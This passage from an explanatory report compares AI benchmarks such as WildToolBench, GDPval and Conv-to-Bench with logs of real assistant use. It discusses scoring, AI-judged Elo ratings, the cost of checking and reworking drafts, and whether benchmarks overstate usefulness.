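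- **Instruction transitions** occur when a user moves between setting a task, asking a follow-up question, explaining something and chatting. The assistant has to decide each time whether to use a tool, answer directly or ask for more information.

Yu and colleagues used models to generate the conversations rather than taking them from the logs. They gave one model samples of real use as examples, had it write new scenarios, and used other models to play the user and the assistant. People then checked the tasks and marked the correct tool calls. The final set has 256 conversations with four tasks each.

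The best of the 57 models completed 14.5 per cent of the conversations, although it got 61 per cent of individual tasks right. A conversation counted as complete only if all four tasks were correct, and a model with a 61 per cent chance on each would complete all four about 14 per cent of the time (0.61⁴). The strict scoring therefore explains much of the low figure.

Even so, the models had difficulty with longer conversations. The best model's accuracy fell from 78 per cent on the first task to 50 per cent on the fourth, probably because later requests depended more on what had come before.

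WildToolBench does not show how often an assistant would fail an ordinary user, because every conversation contains hidden information and changes of instruction, and the four task types, including one where the assistant has to ask for clarification, are about equally common. The models in the main results, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what assistants can do in late 2026.

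### GDPval and professional work

*GDPval*, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) developed at OpenAI, is the best-known attempt to build a benchmark from office work. They chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US economic output, then selected 44 mostly digital occupations with high total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

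Each task includes a request and usually some files, such as spreadsheets, drawings or recordings, and the model must produce a finished piece of work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one example, in which a technician for a touring band needs a one-page stage plan. The request runs to several hundred words and specifies each musician's position, microphone and speaker, the labels on the page and the order in which to number the connections. A user of a chat assistant might start with "make a stage plan for a five-piece band" and supply the rest after seeing a first attempt.

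Experts compared a model's work with that of a professional in the same occupation on the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly. The experts also worked in that occupation and weren't told which work was the model's. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. In the results Patwardhan and colleagues published in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6 per cent of tasks. GPT-5.5 reached 84.9 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

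Artificial Analysis now runs the same tasks with AI models as judges. It publishes Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. In late November 2026 the top three models were Claude Opus 5.5 (1,866), Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1,857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,856). They were effectively tied, since the margin of error is about 25 points.

The AI-judged ratings seem more favourable to models than OpenAI's figures. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1,000 and rated GPT-5.5 at 1,531. Under the usual Elo formula, GPT-5.5 would therefore beat the professional about 96 per cent of the time. OpenAI's figure is 84.9 per cent, even though it counts ties as well as wins. The difference may arise because the AI judges prefer work by other models, but the two organisations also ran the models with different software. Artificial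 Analysis (2026) changed its reference point in September, so its current ratings are not comparable with those from June.

### GDPval beside logged work

GDPval is closer to office work than an exam is, but it still differs from what the logs show in four ways:

| | GDPval | Logged work |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | Experts select examples of their work, with at least 30 tasks per occupation | Users bring whatever they want help with |
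| Completeness of the request | Experts rated 89% of requests well specified | 88% of typed coding requests gave little beyond the problem |
| Number of turns | One request | About 13 prompts per session in SWE-chat |
| Who judges the result | An expert who compares it with a professional's work | The user, who rarely leaves a rating, or a model that reads the transcript |

GDPval tasks would take a professional about seven hours on average, compared with 3.1 hours for the tasks in Claude chats from November 2025, by Claude's own estimate. Much of Microsoft 365 Copilot use is editing. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on proprietary software, personal data, unwritten knowledge or communication between people. This excludes questions about a colleague's email, which are common on Copilot.

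**Completeness of the request.** The experts judged whether a request was as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work. Their answer suggests that professionals expect a fuller brief from a manager or client than many people give an AI agent. Giving an agent a shorter brief may be sensible, since correcting a draft it wrote in two minutes requires much less effort than correcting a colleague's day of work. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut requests to 42 per cent of their original length, on average, because it struggled to work out the missing context.

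**Number of turns.** An agent may take many steps on a GDPval task, but it takes them without user input. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 24 steps per task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, by contrast, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it at about half of all prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns.

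In GDPval, experts in the occupation judge the work and can see a professional's version. They still agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time, so good work is partly a matter of taste. In real use, users judge the result. They know who will read a report and what it is for, which an outside expert has to infer. But users may lack the knowledge to spot an error, and they seldom have another version to compare.

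### Turning conversations into benchmarks

Researchers can also build a benchmark directly from people's conversations. *Conv-to-Bench* (dos Santos, Castro and colleagues, 2026) did this for programming, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for most of the processing. The method combines everything a user asked for into one instruction, then turns that instruction into a checklist.

Suppose someone asks for a script to rename photos, then adds that the date should come first, and later complains that the script fails on an empty folder. The combined instruction would be to write a script that renames photos with the date first. The checklist might include questions about whether the script renames the files, puts the date first and handles an empty folder. A model's score is the share of these questions that another model answers with "yes".

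The researchers began with two million conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, and narrowed them down in several stages:

| Stage | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| Both collections | 2,000,000 |
| English, not flagged as toxic, and in groups that appear to concern programming | 56,680 |
| Random sample | 1,000 |
| Confirmed as programming | 545 |
| Clear enough to test and not dependent on missing files | 387 |

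The researchers excluded most of the conversations because they concerned other subjects or because a small sample saved money. The last stage matters more for realism. It removed 29 per cent of the confirmed programming conversations because their instructions were vague, ambiguous or dependent on files that were not in the log, all of which are common in real work. Combining the messages into one instruction also removes the need to handle requirements that arrive late.

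This filtering is reasonable because graders can't fairly mark an answer without knowing what the user wanted. But the resulting tasks, though they cover real subjects, are more complete than real requests usually are. Only 256 of the 2,851 checklist questions came from users' feedback on an answer, so the benchmark mostly tests whether a model follows instructions.

Other researchers keep the conversation's multiple turns by having a model play the user. Baumann and colleagues report that SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT both do this with material from SWE-chat. *UserSWE* (2026) also tests coding agents in multi-turn conversations. It is difficult to make a simulated user behave like a person. Yu and colleagues argue that simulated users are unrealistically flawless, which makes the tasks too easy.

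### The case for fixed benchmarks

The first advantage of a fixed benchmark is that it keeps conditions equal, which logs cannot do because users choose their own tasks. Kim and colleagues could not have attributed the fall in scores to the requests if the code or the tests had also changed. If they had compared SWE-bench scores with success in SWE-chat sessions, the tasks and the programs would have differed too.

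Known answers are the second advantage, because they reveal mistakes that users miss. But they can be incomplete, as the Sphinx example shows. The maintainer fixed the glossary fault within days, and SWE-bench bases its task on that fix. Nine days later, another user complained that Sphinx could no longer match terms typed with different capitals, and the maintainer had to change the program again. A model that reproduced the first fix, including this side effect, would pass.

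Models may also have been trained on a benchmark's public answers. The Sphinx fix, for example, has been online since 2020. Kim and colleagues found that casual wording alone barely changed the scores, which suggests that models were not relying on the exact text of the reports, though they could still have recognised the fault. Artificial Analysis keeps the data for some of its other benchmarks private so that developers cannot prepare for them.

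Patwardhan and colleagues' third argument is that usage data lag behind what models can do. Businesses took years or decades to reorganise around electricity and computers, so a log from the early years would have recorded few of the later uses. A benchmark can test a task before anyone brings it to an assistant. It can also include enough rare but dangerous requests to measure how a model handles them, which hospitals need to know.

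This is a strong argument for testing what models can do, but it isn't evidence that people will use them for those tasks, particularly when the work depends on information an employer won't share.

### Do benchmarks overstate usefulness?

RealSWE supports a limited version of this claim. Models solved about a seventh fewer tasks on the first attempt when requests gave less detail, so SWE-bench scores are likely to overstate how well models handle one-line requests.

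But users can reply after a failed first attempt. Suppose a model solves 54 of 100 tasks from full reports and 46 from short requests. If users' replies help the model solve half of the other 54 short requests, the total rises to 73. The benchmark score of 54 would then understate how many tasks get done, although it would leave out the users' work of checking and correcting.

In SWE-chat, a model rated 87.5 per cent of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, yet developers kept only 59 per cent of the code that agents wrote in the version they saved. Some of the discarded code may have been useful as an experiment. The success ratings could be too high, because the dataset may lack sessions that people abandoned. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average rating would fall from 73 to 59 if a fifth of all sessions were missing and deserved a score of zero. The developers in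 the dataset had chosen to log their sessions in public, so other developers may get different results.

Patwardhan and colleagues show how much checking can reduce the benefit. They assume that an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − success rate) × time by hand

On average, the expert would need 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and beat the expert on 39 per cent of tasks. If the expert reviewed every draft and redid the other 61 per cent of tasks alone, the expected time per task would be about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced a draft about 90 times as fast as the expert, but with checking and rework the expert would finish only 1.12 times as fast as when working alone.

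A higher success rate shortens the work considerably. At 85 per cent, the expected time would be about 174 minutes, 2.3 times as fast as working alone, and most of it would be spent reviewing. The formula overstates the time in one respect, because it assumes that the expert discards every inadequate draft, when people can often repair one. It also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

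In one respect, GDPval understates usefulness. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29 per cent of the losing work as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3 per cent as catastrophic. A manager who needs a decent draft by noon might be happy with work that GDPval counts as a loss.

Benchmark scores are misleading if someone reads an 85 per cent score as the share of their work they can hand over without checking, but they don't overstate usefulness by any fixed amount.

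### Do benchmarks measure something else?

A benchmark could score every model too high and still rank the best one first. But if it measured the wrong ability, the ranking should change when the tasks become more realistic.

In RealSWE, the ranking mostly held, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the original and realistic scores. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, but it finished only half a point ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus. The change in rank could matter to a buyer, since MiMo V2.5 Pro cost less than half as much per task, but it does not suggest that the two versions test unrelated abilities.

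Conv-to-Bench supports the same conclusion. Its ranking of models had a correlation of up to 1.0 with that of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark written by experts. This agreement is less impressive because the comparison covered at most eight models, and filtering out some conversations had made the remaining requests more like benchmark tasks. A benchmark built from the discarded conversations might have ranked the models differently.

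WildToolBench provides some contrary evidence. GPT-5 completed 5.9 per cent of its conversations, about half the share completed by the older GPT-4o (11.7 per cent). Following a conversation may be a separate skill that other benchmarks miss. The marking may also have penalised something about how GPT-5 uses tools, so this result alone does not settle the question.

User satisfaction is a weaker test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025 and found no significant difference in satisfaction between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, despite their different benchmark results. But the respondents came mainly from online technology forums. Fewer than 60 had used Claude or DeepSeek, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. People may also be equally satisfied with two assistants because both are good enough for what they ask.

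The claim is most convincing for the range of tasks. In SWE-chat, requests to write new code and requests to fix bugs each made up about 12 per cent of prompts. Requests to explain existing code were more common, at 18 per cent, and another 13 per cent concerned routine work with Git, which tracks versions of code. SWE-bench tests only writing new code and fixing bugs. It may rank models well for fixing bugs but be a poor guide for a developer who mainly wants help understanding someone else's program.
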